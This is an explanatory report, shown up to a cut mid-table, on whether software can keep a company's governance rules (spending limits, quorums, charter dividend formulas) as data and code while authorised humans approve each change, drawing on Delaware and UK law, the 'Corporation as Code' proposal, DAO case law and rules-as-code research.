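# Can corporate governance be algorithmised while humans keep authority over changes to it?

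## How a company's governance rules are made and changed

Corporate governance is the system of rules and practices by which people direct and control a company. Companies can write some of these rules as data and code, which software can monitor, test and redraft. The question is whether software could keep a company's rules continuously up to date while an authorised human must approve each change before it takes effect.

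Governance rules determine who in a company may decide what, by what procedure and within what limits. Examples include a cap on what a manager may spend without approval and the minimum number of directors who must attend a board meeting before the board can make decisions. These rules appear in different documents, some override others, and the people who can change one rule often can't change another.

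### Shareholders, directors and officers

A company is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and owe money in its own name. Its shareholders (called stockholders in American statutes) vote on a few major matters, most importantly the election of the board of directors. Under section 141 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which covers companies formed in that state, the board rather than the shareholders manages the business or directs the people who do. Delaware is the main example in what follows because so many large American companies are incorporated there.

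Directors, who in Delaware must be human beings, make decisions as a group. Unless the company has chosen otherwise, a majority of all the directors must be present for a decision to be valid (a quorum), and a majority of those present decides. The board normally appoints the officers, such as the chief executive and the head of finance, and the officers hire and instruct managers. Holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove a director, with or without a reason.

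Directors and officers owe the company and its shareholders fiduciary duties, the duties of someone who looks after other people's affairs. Delaware's courts recognise a duty of care, which requires directors to inform themselves and think before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the company's interests before their own. Disloyalty is the more serious breach. Under section 102 of the Delaware Code, a company's founding document may excuse directors from paying damages for a careless decision, but not for a disloyal one or one they made in bad faith. Both duties apply when a board changes the company's rules, because approving a change is itself a decision.

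### The layers of rules

A company's rules form a hierarchy, and a higher rule overrides any lower rule that contradicts it. The statute is at the top, and only the legislature can change it. Delaware's legislature, for instance, amended section 242, which governs changes to charters, with effect from 1 August 2026. Much of the statute consists of defaults that a company may replace with its own terms, within limits. For example, the default quorum for a board is a majority of the directors. The bylaws may lower it unless the charter forbids that, but no company may go below one third.

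The charter ranks below the statute. It is the founding document that the company files with the state, and Delaware calls it the certificate of incorporation. Of the rules a company can change itself, the charter takes the most work to change. Under section 242 of the Delaware Code, the board must first adopt a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable. The amendment then needs a majority of all outstanding shares entitled to vote on it, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If the amendment would harm the special rights of one class of shares, a majority of that class must also approve it. The company must then file a certificate with the Secretary of State for the amendment to take effect. The board may abandon the amendment after shareholders approve it but before the filing takes effect, if its resolution reserved that right.

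The order of these steps gives the board and the shareholders each a veto over charter amendments, and shareholders cannot start an amendment themselves, according to the commentary on H2O, an open casebook platform for law teaching. Some small changes, such as a new company name, do not need a shareholder vote unless the charter expressly requires one. A charter can also contain terms that make it harder to change. If it requires a two-thirds vote for some action, removing that requirement takes a two-thirds vote too.

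Bylaws are internal rules that rank below the charter and cover matters such as meetings, notice and officers' duties. Section 109 gives shareholders the power to change them, and the charter may give directors the same power without taking it from shareholders. Most charters do so, according to H2O's *DGCL Sec. 109*, so both groups can change the bylaws and sometimes adopt ones that conflict. Bylaw changes don't have to be filed with the state, and the votes are easier to win than for a charter amendment. By default, shareholders need only a majority of the shares present or represented at a meeting with a quorum, and directors need only a majority of the directors present at theirs.

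In a British company, the articles of association cover most of what a Delaware company divides between its charter and bylaws. Under section 21 of the *Companies Act 2006*, shareholders amend the articles by special resolution, which section 283 defines as a majority of at least 75 per cent. When votes are counted by shareholding at a meeting, that means 75 per cent of the votes cast, whereas Delaware requires a simple majority of all shares entitled to vote. If a company has 100 voting shares and the holders of 60 vote, a Delaware charter amendment needs 51 votes in favour and an amendment to British articles needs 45. The British threshold is easier to reach whenever turnout is below two thirds.

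A British company must send its new articles to the registrar within 15 days after an amendment takes effect, so the filing records a change that is already in force. Shareholders can also entrench a provision, making it harder to amend than by special resolution, but only when they form the company or by unanimous agreement later. Unanimous agreement can always undo the entrenchment.

Board policies and committee charters form the next layer down. A policy might cover spending, conflicts of interest or the use of software, while a committee charter defines what a group of directors, such as the audit committee, may decide on the board's behalf. The board makes and changes them by ordinary resolution, with no shareholder vote. It can delegate most of its managerial power to a committee, but not the power to change bylaws or to approve most matters that the statute reserves for a shareholder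 vote.

The lowest layer consists of delegations to managers, which set who may sign a contract, hire a deputy or approve an invoice. Whoever grants such authority can ordinarily narrow it or take it back. Under the default articles for British private companies, in *The Companies (Model Articles) Regulations 2008*, directors may delegate on whatever terms they think fit, permit further delegation, and revoke or alter any delegation. An email from an authorised officer can be enough to make a change. This layer probably changes more often than all the others combined, and shareholders see less of it than of any other.

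### An example company

Four rules from an invented company will serve as examples throughout. The company is a mid-sized Delaware corporation with nine directors. It has ordinary shares and one class of preferred shares, whose holders receive dividends before ordinary shareholders do. Its charter lets the board amend the bylaws, and the company has kept the statutory defaults on voting.

| Rule | Layer | Who may change it | Smallest vote that suffices |
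|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A plant manager may spend up to $50,000 on a single purchase without further approval | Board policy | The board | Three directors, if five attend |
| 2. Five of the nine directors make a quorum | Bylaws | The board or the shareholders | Three directors, if five attend; or a majority of the shares present at a shareholders' meeting |
| 3. The preferred shareholders together receive a yearly dividend of 10 per cent of the previous year's net profit | Charter | The board and the shareholders jointly, followed by a filing | Three directors, if five attend; a majority of all voting shares; and a majority of the preferred shares if the change would harm them |
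| 4. No change to rules 1, 2 or 3 takes effect until an authorised human has approved it | Bylaws | The board or the shareholders | The same as for rule 2 |

As the last column shows, three of the nine directors can change every rule in the table except the dividend formula. If those three lowered the quorum to three, the minimum the statute allows for a board of nine, two directors could make the next change. Some governance rules thus determine how easily people can change the others, so a small edit to one of them can matter more than a large edit to a spending limit.

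The Delaware Code allows the rights attached to shares to depend on facts outside the charter, such as last year's profit, as long as the charter clearly states how those facts affect the rights. The sum due to the preferred shareholders under the dividend formula can therefore change every year without any change to the charter's text. However, the shareholders are paid only if the directors declare a dividend. Section 170 allows the directors to do so only out of the company's surplus or, if it has none, out of recent net profits.

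Rule 4 matters most for the spending limit, because a busy board might otherwise let software change it. It adds little for the dividend formula, because changing that requires a charter amendment, which directors and shareholders already have to vote on.

### Why change is slow

A company that wants to change a dividend formula in its charter must first put the proposal to its board, which usually means waiting for the next board meeting. The board then calls a special shareholders' meeting or adds the amendment to the agenda of the annual meeting, which may be most of a year away. Section 222 of the Delaware Code requires that shareholders get between 10 and 60 days' notice. If they approve the amendment, the company must then file it with the state.

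Yet the law allows companies to act much faster than this. Directors can act without meeting if they all consent in writing or electronically, and a director may sign in advance, with the consent taking effect on a later date or event within 60 days. Under section 228, unless the charter rules it out, shareholders with enough votes to approve a measure can do so by written consent, without a meeting or prior notice. A company with a single dominant owner and an agreeable board could amend its charter in an afternoon. Where thousands of people hold the shares, nobody can gather the signatures that quickly, so a meeting is more practical. Some of that delay is useful because the notice period gives shareholders time to read what they are about to approve.

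Directors' working conditions explain the rest. Jørgensen (2026), writing with Marlen Heide of the World Economic Forum in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, points out that boards meet only periodically, that directors serve part-time, and that they rely heavily on information from the managers they oversee. Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, which sells software to boards and so gains from this diagnosis, but few people who know boards would dispute it. Section 141 even protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees.

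If prices rise and a replacement part now costs $60,000, the plant manager may start splitting orders in two to stay under the $50,000 limit. The rule no longer fits the business, but only the manager and perhaps someone in accounts know that. The board finds out only if one of them reports it, an officer puts it on the agenda, and the directors reach that item before the meeting ends. Amending the policy would then take five minutes, so nearly all the delay comes from noticing the problem and bringing it to the board. Software that monitors every purchase order could plausibly shorten that delay, but it could do much less about the weeks that a charter amendment spends waiting for shareholders.

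### How boards use AI in late 2026

Boards have begun to use AI, mostly to prepare for meetings. Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, relays a report by *The Times* that in April Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest firms on the London stock market, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. Its executives and directors reportedly use the agent to plan agendas, analyse material before high-level meetings and counter human bias. An executive at IQ-EQ, a firm that administers around 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that AI mostly summarises board papers and tidies up minutes. Some uses are more adventurous. The director of one acquisitive company, for example, has the AI argue against every deal. In all of these cases the software helps people make decisions under existing rules and does not redraft the rules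 themselves.

In a Board Intelligence survey of more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs, 49 per cent of directors said that their board was actively reviewing which decisions humans should continue to make as AI improves. Board Intelligence builds AI software for boards, so it has a commercial interest in showing that boards take the subject seriously. The sample also mixed directors with executives, so the percentage may be based on well under 400 directors. And a board that is reviewing the matter may not have decided anything. Boards' use of AI also seems to be at an early stage. Jørgensen cites a July 2026 finding by the accounting firm Deloitte that nearly half of public companies had yet to formally enable or standardise the use of AI in board work, and that most had no AI policy written for the board itself.

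## Writing governance rules as data and code

A company can algorithmise its governance rules by writing them so that software can read, check, apply or redraft them. The company may hand over very little authority or a great deal, depending on whether the software records the rules, applies them, makes decisions under them or revises them.

### Four things software can do with a rule

Recording is the most limited of these. For the example company, a database entry could store the board's quorum as the number five, along with the bylaw that sets it, the resolution that adopted it and the date it took effect. A director could then look up the quorum for any past meeting, but the entry would not check or enforce it.

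Software applies a rule by working out its result in a particular case. If last year's net profit was $8 million, a program can multiply it by the charter's 10 per cent and report a preferred shareholders' dividend of $800,000. How much force the result has is a separate choice. In *On the use of smart hybrid contracts to provide flexibility*, Molina-Jimenez and Felizia (2023) distinguish monitoring code, which lets an act go ahead and records whether it complied, from enforcing code, which intercepts the act and blocks it if it breaks the rule. With the spending limit, a monitoring program would report a $60,000 purchase to head office, and an enforcing program would refuse to send the order. Molina-Jimenez and Felizia favour monitoring unless prevention is strictly necessary, because people can then take account of unusual circumstances.

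The spending limit caps how much the plant manager may spend but doesn't specify what to buy. If the company let an AI agent choose between a pump for $38,000 and a better one for $44,000, the agent would be using discretion that the rule gives to the manager, without changing the rule.

Revising a rule means redrafting it. Software might detect that the plant keeps splitting its orders and draft a new limit of $65,000. Under the example company's fourth rule, that draft has no effect until an authorised human approves it.

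Software that makes purchases under a spending limit may have no power to change that limit, and a separate program that buys nothing may redraft it. Human authority over changes is mainly at stake when software revises rules. Software can only redraft rules it can read, so a company must first record its rules in a machine-readable form.

### The company as structured records

In *Corporation as Code*, a conceptual paper, Beauchamp-Tremblay and Boivin Couillard (2026) describe in detail how a company could write its governance rules as data and code. They argue that lawyers have digitised paper documents without rethinking them. Minutes and share certificates are now PDFs, but someone still has to read them to find out who owns what. When a company amends its bylaws, it issues a complete new document, so anyone who wants the history of one provision has to compare the versions.

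*IV. The Corporation as Code*, the paper's central section, replaces the pile of documents with linked records of five kinds: the company, its classes of shares, its shareholders, its directors and officers, and its resolutions. Each record is a short list of named values. A director's record, for example, gives the date of her appointment and the number of the resolution that appointed her. The scheme is only an illustration, and its governance rules all concern shares, such as how many votes each share carries. A quorum or a spending limit would need its own record, which would be easy to add.

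The records change only through logged acts. Programmers use version-control systems such as Git, which store every alteration to a program as a separate entry, called a commit, with its author, time and purpose. Beauchamp-Tremblay and Boivin Couillard treat each corporate act as a commit too. In one of their examples, a company issues a million shares to a venture fund. The commit lists the records it creates or updates, the board resolution that authorised the issue, the directors who approved it and their signatures. Replaying the commits in order up to a chosen date reconstructs the company as it stood on that date. For the example company, a higher spending limit might look like this:

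```
{
  "rule": "plant_manager_spending_limit",
  "old_value": 50000,
  "new_value": 60000,
  "proposed_by": "purchasing-monitor",
  "authorised_by": "board-resolution-14",
  "approved_by": ["director-2", "director-5", "director-7"],
  "takes_effect": "2026-12-01"
}
```

The entry records whoever proposed the change separately from the people who put it into force. *II. From Paper Artifacts to Data Structures*, by Beauchamp-Tremblay and Boivin Couillard, adds separate permissions for reading, proposing and approving. A company could therefore let a program propose new spending limits but allow only directors to approve them.

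Software checks each entry before it joins the record. It can require that a new share issue name an existing class of shares, or that a director's appointment rest on an approved resolution. For larger reorganisations, *VIII. Beyond AI as a Patch* has an AI assistant write both the script that makes the changes and the tests that check the result, for instance that every subsidiary has a parent company and that ownership percentages add up to 100. A lawyer then reads a list of every value that would change, and doesn't need to be able to read the script. Such tests are much better at catching malformed changes than unwise ones. A mistyped limit of $600,000 would pass any test that only requires a positive number. And if the assistant misunderstood the lawyer's instruction, its tests might well repeat the misunderstanding.

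Directors approve a change by signing the data itself. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and altering a single digit of the file produces a different string. A director who digitally signs the hash of the new record has therefore signed that exact version. If someone later changes 60,000 to 600,000, the record no longer matches the hash she signed, and a computer can detect this at once.

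Few directors would want to read raw data, so Beauchamp-Tremblay and Boivin Couillard suggest a viewer that displays it as an ordinary board resolution. The director then has to trust the viewer, which they liken to trusting that a PDF reflects what the company's lawyers drafted. This comparison somewhat understates the risk, because someone who signs a PDF signs the page she read, whereas a faulty viewer could show her $60,000 when the data she is signing contains $600,000. They also propose storing the displayed document with the signed data, which would at least leave some evidence of what she saw.

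### Four resignations and one approval

Their most detailed example is a group of four companies, with a parent in Delaware and subsidiaries in Britain, Canada and Singapore. The group's chief lawyer, who sits on all four boards, resigns. With paper records, this requires four resignation letters, four board resolutions that follow different national conventions, updates to four minute books, notices to the registries, and signatures from people in several time zones. If one document has the wrong date, the error may be found only months later, when a buyer's or investor's lawyers examine the group.

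The script that replaces this work loops through the director's current appointments. For each one, it records the resignation, fills in a board resolution from a template for that country and prepares the registry's form. It then gathers the results into one bundle and runs the validation checks, stopping if any fails. The four companies' official records change only after a lawyer reads the documents and approves the bundle, and either all four change or none do. The software sends the filings directly to registries that accept them that way and queues the rest.

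Beauchamp-Tremblay and Boivin Couillard add that a fifth subsidiary would require no additional logic. That is true only if somebody has already written a correct template for that subsidiary's country, and writing the template requires much of the legal skill. A mistake in the template would also recur in every later resignation.

The example shows how software can prepare an act that a person approves, but it is an easy case. A resignation changes who sits on the board but not the rules about the board. The director has already decided to leave, so the lawyer only has to check that the paperwork is right. Someone approving a new spending limit also has to judge whether the limit is a good idea.

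### Representation, execution and the DAO

Beauchamp-Tremblay and Boivin Couillard write that their model concerns "representation, not execution". It changes how a company keeps its records, while directors and officers still make decisions and courts still enforce the law. They also accept that some of a company's information will never fit into neat records.

The proposal has real precedents, but they are narrower. Companies House, the British company registry, lets programs fetch directors' appointments and filing histories as data. Since 2018 the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required financial filings in a format that both people and machines can read. *III. Existing Approaches and Their Limits* describes commercial products such as Carta and Diligent Entities, which hold share ownership, officers' appointments and compliance deadlines as data and generate documents from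 it. These systems show that recording facts about companies works at scale, but they are weaker evidence that rules such as spending limits and quorums can be written as data and code.

Section 224 of the Delaware Code, which they cite in *X. Risks, Objections, and Governance Concerns*, allows a company to keep its records in databases. They also want the data to be the authoritative version and documents to be printouts of it, but that can't work for every layer of rules. A Delaware charter amendment takes effect through a filing with the state, so if the database and the filed certificate give different dividend formulas, the company can't rely on the database. The data could more plausibly be the authoritative version of bylaws and board policies, which a company doesn't have to file. In *I. Introduction*, they leave aside whether registries would accept such data as filings and how courts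 would treat it as evidence.

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) uses code to execute decisions. Its rules are smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain jointly) that run when they receive specified inputs. Members typically hold tokens that carry votes. A member submits a proposal, the others vote, and if enough agree, the program carries it out, for instance by releasing money from a shared fund. No officer has to act on the result, and an officer who thinks it is a mistake may have no way to stop it.

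Suppose a typing error changes the example company's quorum from five to four in its database, and four directors meet and vote to pay a supplier. Nobody approved a quorum of four, so anyone with standing can challenge the vote, and the company can correct its database. If a DAO's program contains the same error, it counts the four votes and pays. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) points out that, for those enthusiasts who hold that code is law, even unexpected behaviour caused by a fault in the code counts as a feature.

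Carla Reyes, Andrea Tosato and Andrew Hinkes argue in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *We Need to Stop Confusing Code for Law* that code determines what people are able to do, but only law determines what they are allowed to do. They cite *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, in which the participants had organised solely through smart contracts and believed this would shield them from personal liability. By their account, the court held that without a formal legal entity the participants had formed an ordinary partnership, which left each of them liable for a $55 million hack. They also criticise a Wyoming statute that permits "algorithmically managed" DAOs, because a smart contract only reacts to inputs and can't exercise the judgement that managing an organisation requires.

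An organisation can combine the two forms. Some DAOs have set up a Wyoming company or a Cayman foundation to gain legal personality. Beauchamp-Tremblay and Boivin Couillard accept in *V. Distinguishing DAOs and On-Chain Organizations* that a company could connect its records to voting on a blockchain. Reyes, Tosato and Hinkes also accept that people can give code legal force through a contract or an organisation's governing documents. The example company's board could resolve, for instance, that the purchasing system shall block any order above the limit. The resolution would give the block legal authority, but the code still couldn't override the statute or relieve directors of their duties.

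### How far code can capture a rule

Some governance rules can be written as code almost word for word. Code for the quorum rule only has to count the directors present and let the board act if there are at least five. But those directors must also act in good faith and with reasonable care, and no list of conditions settles in advance whether they have done so. Lawyers call such obligations standards, and courts decide what they require case by case, based on facts such as how much time the board had and what it already knew. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Australian commentators who conclude that only prescriptive rules go easily into code, and that a person has to decide wherever a provision calls for judgement.

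Even rules that consist mostly of numbers have edges that call for judgement, as the example company's four rules show.

| Rule | What software can compute | What still takes judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Spending limit | Whether an order exceeds $50,000 | Whether two orders on the same day are really one purchase |
| 2. Quorum | Whether five directors have joined the meeting | Whether a director whose video link kept failing was present |
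| 3. Dividend formula | 10 per cent of a given net profit | How much of what customers owe will ever arrive, which affects the profit |
| 4. Human approval | Whether an authorised person has signed | Whether that person gave the change any thought |

A company can define some of these boundaries more precisely. For example, it could count all orders from one supplier within 30 days as a single purchase. That would stop the plant manager from splitting an order between Monday and Tuesday. But it would also combine two unrelated repairs in the same month, and a determined manager could still split an order by waiting until day 31 to place the second part.

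*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) examines German rules on minimum volumes for hospitals, which combine a numerical threshold with a standard. Insurers' decisions can also depend on whether there are "justified substantial doubts", a judgement that Bae concludes nobody can encode. Over four years of decisions, the share of below-threshold sites that nevertheless qualified rose from 34 to 64 per cent. A program that checked only the threshold would have wrongly rejected about a third of those sites at first and nearly two thirds by the end.

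Language models will readily produce an opinion on whether a director acted in good faith, and that opinion may be a decent forecast of what a judge would decide. But software that does this is making the judgement itself, rather than working out the consequences of one that people have already made. Beauchamp-Tremblay and Boivin Couillard would rather have an AI agent refer ambiguous cases to a human. Molina-Jimenez and Felizia propose much the same, with programs that stop and wait for a person or, in borderline cases, a committee. Either approach works only if the software can detect that a case is ambiguous. A program that compares each order with a $50,000 limit would not flag two orders of $30,000, even though together they exceed it.

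### Who makes the choices in translation

Some scholars want to write company law as code, an approach called "rules as code" when governments apply it to legislation. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do We Need a Digital Corporate Law?*, Chen Wang and Ke Xu propose "Rules of Corporate Law as Code", which both people and machines could read and execute. They expect clearer rules, easier compliance and fewer ambiguities for companies to exploit. Yet they also recommend that company law respond to new technology with flexible principles instead of rigid rules, and principles are harder to write as code.

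In *Development of Management Systems Using Artificial Intelligence Systems and Machine Learning Methods*, a dissertation on AI for boards of directors, Romanova (2025) proposes "algorithmic law". A company would write each governance principle twice, in ordinary language for human directors and in mathematics for AI systems. If the ordinary version requires fair treatment of employees, the mathematical version would specify how to calculate fairness and the range of values that counts as fair.

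Romanova's best evidence that rules can be written this way comes from tax law. "Market price" is a vague term, but the OECD recommends narrowing it to a statistical range, and Kazakhstan's law on transactions between related parties prescribes the median. Tax professionals understand both. But a price can fall inside the range and still differ from the median, so whoever picks the formula also decides some of the cases. Whoever picks a formula for fairness has even more to decide, because machine learning has more than twenty definitions of it, according to a survey Romanova cites.

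The main objection to rules as code is that translating a rule into code always involves choices about how to interpret it. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* warns that this lets developers build their own interpretation of the law into the software. Romanova concedes that a translator has to settle questions the legislator left open, and that the translation adds or loses something. She argues that the company must therefore make these choices itself and state them openly, because otherwise unauthorised people such as programmers are managing the company.

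Bae's main experiment suggests how much coding choices can matter. Korean law defines which firms count as small or medium-sized, and applying the definition requires at least five provisions across four layers of law. Bae wrote the definition as code and compared its answers with the status that listed companies had disclosed, across 10,901 yearly observations. The two agreed 83–86 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 89–90 per cent once the code included a transitional provision, outside the main text of the law, that let some firms keep their old status until March 2018. Perfect agreement was not the goal, because companies can misreport their status. Lawyers can read the transitional provision in two ways, and a competent person coding in good faith could have chosen either. The readings gave different answers in 189 cases, and the companies' disclosures matched Bae's preferred reading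 in 130 of them.

Other studies that Bae surveys have similar findings. Legally trained coders who worked on Australia's Copyright Act produced different versions unless they first agreed on the key terms. Competing interpretations of Italy's electoral law gave different sets of elected deputies when run on data from the 2022 election.

Using a language model for the translation doesn't remove the interpretive choices. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) had models turn parts of an Australian telecommunications code into formal logic, which an experienced human reportedly does at a rate of four or five pages a day. An early attempt turned permission to close a complaint into an obligation to close it. Better instructions fixed that error, but the output still varied between runs, even with settings meant to make it reproducible.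 Today's models are stronger than those tested and probably make fewer outright mistakes, but they still have to choose a reading when a text supports two.

Whoever codes the example company's spending limit will have to decide whether tax and delivery count towards the $50,000, and when two orders count as one purchase. The board has never addressed either question. A developer who answers them alone partly decides what the plant manager may do, and the log will show no change because the limit is still $50,000. The board would do better to treat the code as a draft, and approve it only after someone has run it on a few years of past orders to see where its results differ from what people decided.

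## What counts as a change to a rule

Under the example company's fourth rule, no change to the spending limit, the quorum or the dividend formula takes effect until an authorised human approves it. The protection this gives depends on what counts as a change. If only edits to the text count, software can alter what the plant manager may buy by interpreting the same words differently. If every new result of applying a rule also counts, shareholders have to vote each year on a dividend that anyone can already calculate from the charter.

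In this report, a change to a governance rule alters what the rule permits, requires or forbids in a way the authorised rule had not fixed in advance. Applying a rule produces a result in a particular case but leaves the rule unchanged. Correcting a spelling mistake in the bylaws is not a change, because everyone may still do exactly what they could do before. A new threshold in a program can be a change even if every policy document stays the same.

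### Results that move with the facts

The dividend formula is the easiest case. If net profit falls by a quarter, the preferred shareholders' dividend falls by a quarter too, but the rule hasn't changed, because the dividend is still the 10 per cent of net profit that the shareholders agreed to. If the head of finance started using an "adjusted" profit that left out the cost of closing a warehouse, she would be changing the rule, even though she still multiplied by 10 per cent.

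Delaware law makes a similar distinction for charters. Under section 102(d) of the Delaware Code, most charter terms may depend on "facts ascertainable outside such instrument", provided the charter clearly and explicitly sets out how those facts affect the term. These facts include events and "a determination or action by any person or body, including the corporation". The exceptions include the company's name, the number of its shares and any clause that protects directors from paying damages. The dividend formula relies on a parallel provision in section 151.

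Two decisions by Vice Chancellor Laster, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, show how far these provisions go. In *Colon v. Bumble, Inc*, Laster (2023) upheld a voting formula in the charter of a company that runs dating apps. Each publicly traded share carried one vote, or ten if a "Principal Stockholder" held it. Only the founder and the investment firm Blackstone qualified, and the formula, together with a second class of shares, gave them 92.2 per cent of the votes. The ten-vote right expires seven years after the company went public, or earlier if their combined stake drops below 7.5 per cent. Voting power can therefore shift sharply without anyone amending the charter. Leary, Strauss and Barnett, in *Chancery Court Upholds Identity-Based Voting Within Single Class of Stock*, read the decision as allowing a formula to give different holders different results, so long as it applies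 to every share in the class.

In *Seavitt v. N-Able, Inc*, Laster (2024) limited what a charter can depend on. N-able's charter made its terms on board size, vacancies and the removal of directors "subject to" a separate agreement between the company and two private equity firms. Laster held that these references had no effect because the statute lets a charter depend only on facts, which are specific inputs, and the agreement contained provisions. He also gave two practical reasons. Anyone can read a filed charter, but a private company need not disclose such an agreement. The parties could also rewrite the agreement among themselves, which would in effect amend the charter without a shareholder vote. They had already amended the agreement once, changing their rights to nominate directors and veto decisions.

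Laster accepted that the distinction between facts and provisions can be hard to draw. Jenkins (2024), in *What are “Facts Ascertainable” Outside of a Corporate Charter?*, relays a law firm's summary that a charter may still refer to a private agreement for a limited fact, such as who the parties are or whether someone has breached it. Insiders can have some control over even those facts. Bumble's charter defines its principal stockholders as the parties to an agreement, so admitting a new party would presumably give that party's shares ten times as many votes.

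*Seavitt* is a trial court decision, and on other points it relied on *Moelis*, an earlier case that Delaware's Supreme Court reversed in January 2026. According to the law firm Baker Donelson, the Supreme Court reversed on procedural grounds without reaching the merits, so the reversal does little to weaken Laster's reasoning about section 102(d).

### A limit that follows inflation

The spending limit is a board policy, so section 102(d) doesn't apply to it, and the board could link it to inflation by ordinary resolution. The distinction between an input and a provision is useful all the same. The resolution might contain this formula:

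new limit = $50,000 × (this January's price index ÷ January 2026's price index)

If the index rises from 300 to 312, the limit rises to $52,000. Adopting the formula changes the rule and needs approval, but the later increase only applies the rule, because the board had already decided how the limit would follow the index.

The board also has to name the index and decide how to round the result, whether the limit can fall, and what happens if the publisher revises a figure or discontinues the series. Otherwise whoever maintains the software will make those decisions. If the purchasing system later replaced the consumer price index with a machinery price index, that would be a change to the rule, even if the new index was sensible.

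An advantage of an official index is that the company can't alter it. Stark (2024) notes in *Corporate Charters May Not Incorporate Substantive Provisions of Other Agreements by Reference* that *Seavitt* left open whether a charter could adopt a public rule that private parties can't change, such as a federal securities regulation. A published price index should be an easier case, because it supplies only a number. Government statisticians might still revise their method and change the limit for reasons the directors never considered, but if the board authorised the index "as published", it accepted that possibility in advance.

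### Whether an AI system's determination can be a fact

Suppose the charter based the dividend on net profit "as calculated by the company's accounting system", and that system used AI. Section 102(d) probably allows this, although neither it nor *Seavitt* mentions AI. An AI system is not a person or body in the usual legal sense, but the statute's list of facts is not exhaustive, and it includes determinations by the corporation itself. A company that runs a program and adopts its result has arguably made a determination.

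Legal personality may matter less than it first appears. Nay, the founder of Norm Ai, and Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, (2026) recall a 2023 argument that several states' laws don't clearly prevent an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. If that is right, an AI agent's determination could also be that of a company, which is a legal person.

As Laster recounts, a Delaware court held in 1994 that directors could not set a minimum price for a merger and leave any higher price to a third party. The legislature responded by allowing the price to depend on outside facts, including a person's determination.

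A charter that set the dividend at "whatever percentage the company's AI system considers fair" would be harder to defend. The system's choice might still count as a determination, but the charter would contain almost no explanation of how the dividend was set. Anyone able to alter the model could change the dividend without a shareholder vote, much as N-able's investors could rewrite their agreement. And if the system produced 9 per cent on one run and 11 per cent on the next, it would be unclear which fact shareholders were supposed to ascertain. A court would probably more readily accept an AI system that measures something than one that sets the terms.

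### When the text stays the same

Suppose the board's spending policy also requires the plant manager to send every "material contract" to head office, whatever its price. In January, the software treats a three-year maintenance contract at $40,000 a year as material because it commits the company to $120,000. In June, an engineer edits the prompt (the language model's written instructions) to reduce false alarms, and the software starts counting only the yearly cost. The plant manager can now sign the same contract without sending it to head office, although nobody has edited the policy.

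The objection to rules as code, that whoever interprets a rule can in effect rewrite it, therefore applies to every later edit as well as to the first translation. Approving a text controls conduct only as far as the text determines it, and the word "material" determines rather little. The prompt is much like N-able's private agreement, because it supplies the content of an approved document but people can edit it without the approval that the document requires.

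Beauchamp-Tremblay and Boivin Couillard describe this happening when lawyers use language models to extract data from documents. For example, some partnership agreements mix two standard ways of sharing profits, and whoever writes the prompts has to decide how the software should classify these hybrids. They also argue that most so-called hallucinations in sophisticated systems come from instructions that look unambiguous but leave unusual cases open. They offer no data for this, but if they are right, an engineer acting in good faith could easily change a rule without noticing.

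The way a policy is applied can change without the company editing anything. A supplier can retire the model that applies the policy and send the company's requests to a successor. The new model may classify some contracts differently, even though the policy text and the prompt are the same. Beauchamp-Tremblay and Boivin Couillard warn that such updates can alter the behaviour of previously stable systems, so companies have to keep checking and adjusting them.

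A learning system can change a rule without anyone editing or replacing the rule. Suppose the company's software scores each pair of orders on how likely the manager is to have split one purchase in two. It holds back any pair that scores above 0.80, and raises this threshold when reviewers at head office keep releasing the pairs it holds. Six months later the threshold is 0.90, and a pair that scores 0.85 goes through. If the reviewers released the earlier pairs because they were busy, they have loosened the spending limit without meaning to.

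The company might reply that the board approved the learning method, so each new threshold only applies that method, just as the $52,000 limit applies the inflation formula. This reply has some merit, because both are calculated from data. DAO Model Law's *Commentary 3*, which accompanies a template statute for DAOs, calls a program's conditions deterministic if the same valid input always gives the same result, whenever the program runs. The learning system seems to fail this test, since the same two orders get different results in January and July. But if the input also includes everything the reviewers did in between, the system may pass. A company could therefore describe almost any change as an application of an existing rule by adding enough inputs.

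Section 102(d)'s standard for charters avoids most of this problem, and the board could adopt it for its own policies. Each rule would then have to state clearly which facts matter and how they affect the result. The board could meet that standard by setting the threshold at the score that 95 per cent of last year's pairs fell below, which anyone with the data could check. Approving in advance whatever threshold the system learns would not meet it, so a learned threshold would be a proposed change, with no effect until someone approved it.

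### Approving the interpretation along with the text

The best reply to the objection is to have the board approve more than the text. The authorised rule would include everything that determines how the software applies it: the model version, the prompt, the thresholds and any interpretive guidance, such as definitions and worked examples. For the contract policy, the company's record might look like this:

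```
{
  "rule": "material_contract_referral",
  "text": "spending-policy, paragraph 7",
  "model_version": "contract-reader-3.2",
  "prompt": "prompt-18",
  "referral_threshold": 0.80,
  "guidance": "materiality-examples-4",
  "test_cases": "contracts-2026"
}
```

Editing the prompt or switching to version 3.3 of the model would then require approval. The company would also need a contract that forbids the supplier from replacing the model without telling it, because a record that names version 3.2 is no use if the supplier is running something else.

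Still, a director who sees that 3.2 has become 3.3 learns nothing about what managers may now sign. She needs to know how the two versions behave. The company can find out by running both on a fixed set of test cases and listing every case where their answers differ, which programmers call regression testing. People first settle the correct answers, using past contracts and some invented difficult ones. Here are four such cases with made-up results:

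| Test contract | Answer people settled on | Current version | Proposed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years' maintenance at $40,000 a year | Material | Material | Not material |
| One pump for $44,000 | Not material | Not material | Not material |
| Free software trial that exposes customer data | Material | Not material | Material |
| Two-year forklift lease at $9,000 a year | Not material | Not material | Not material |

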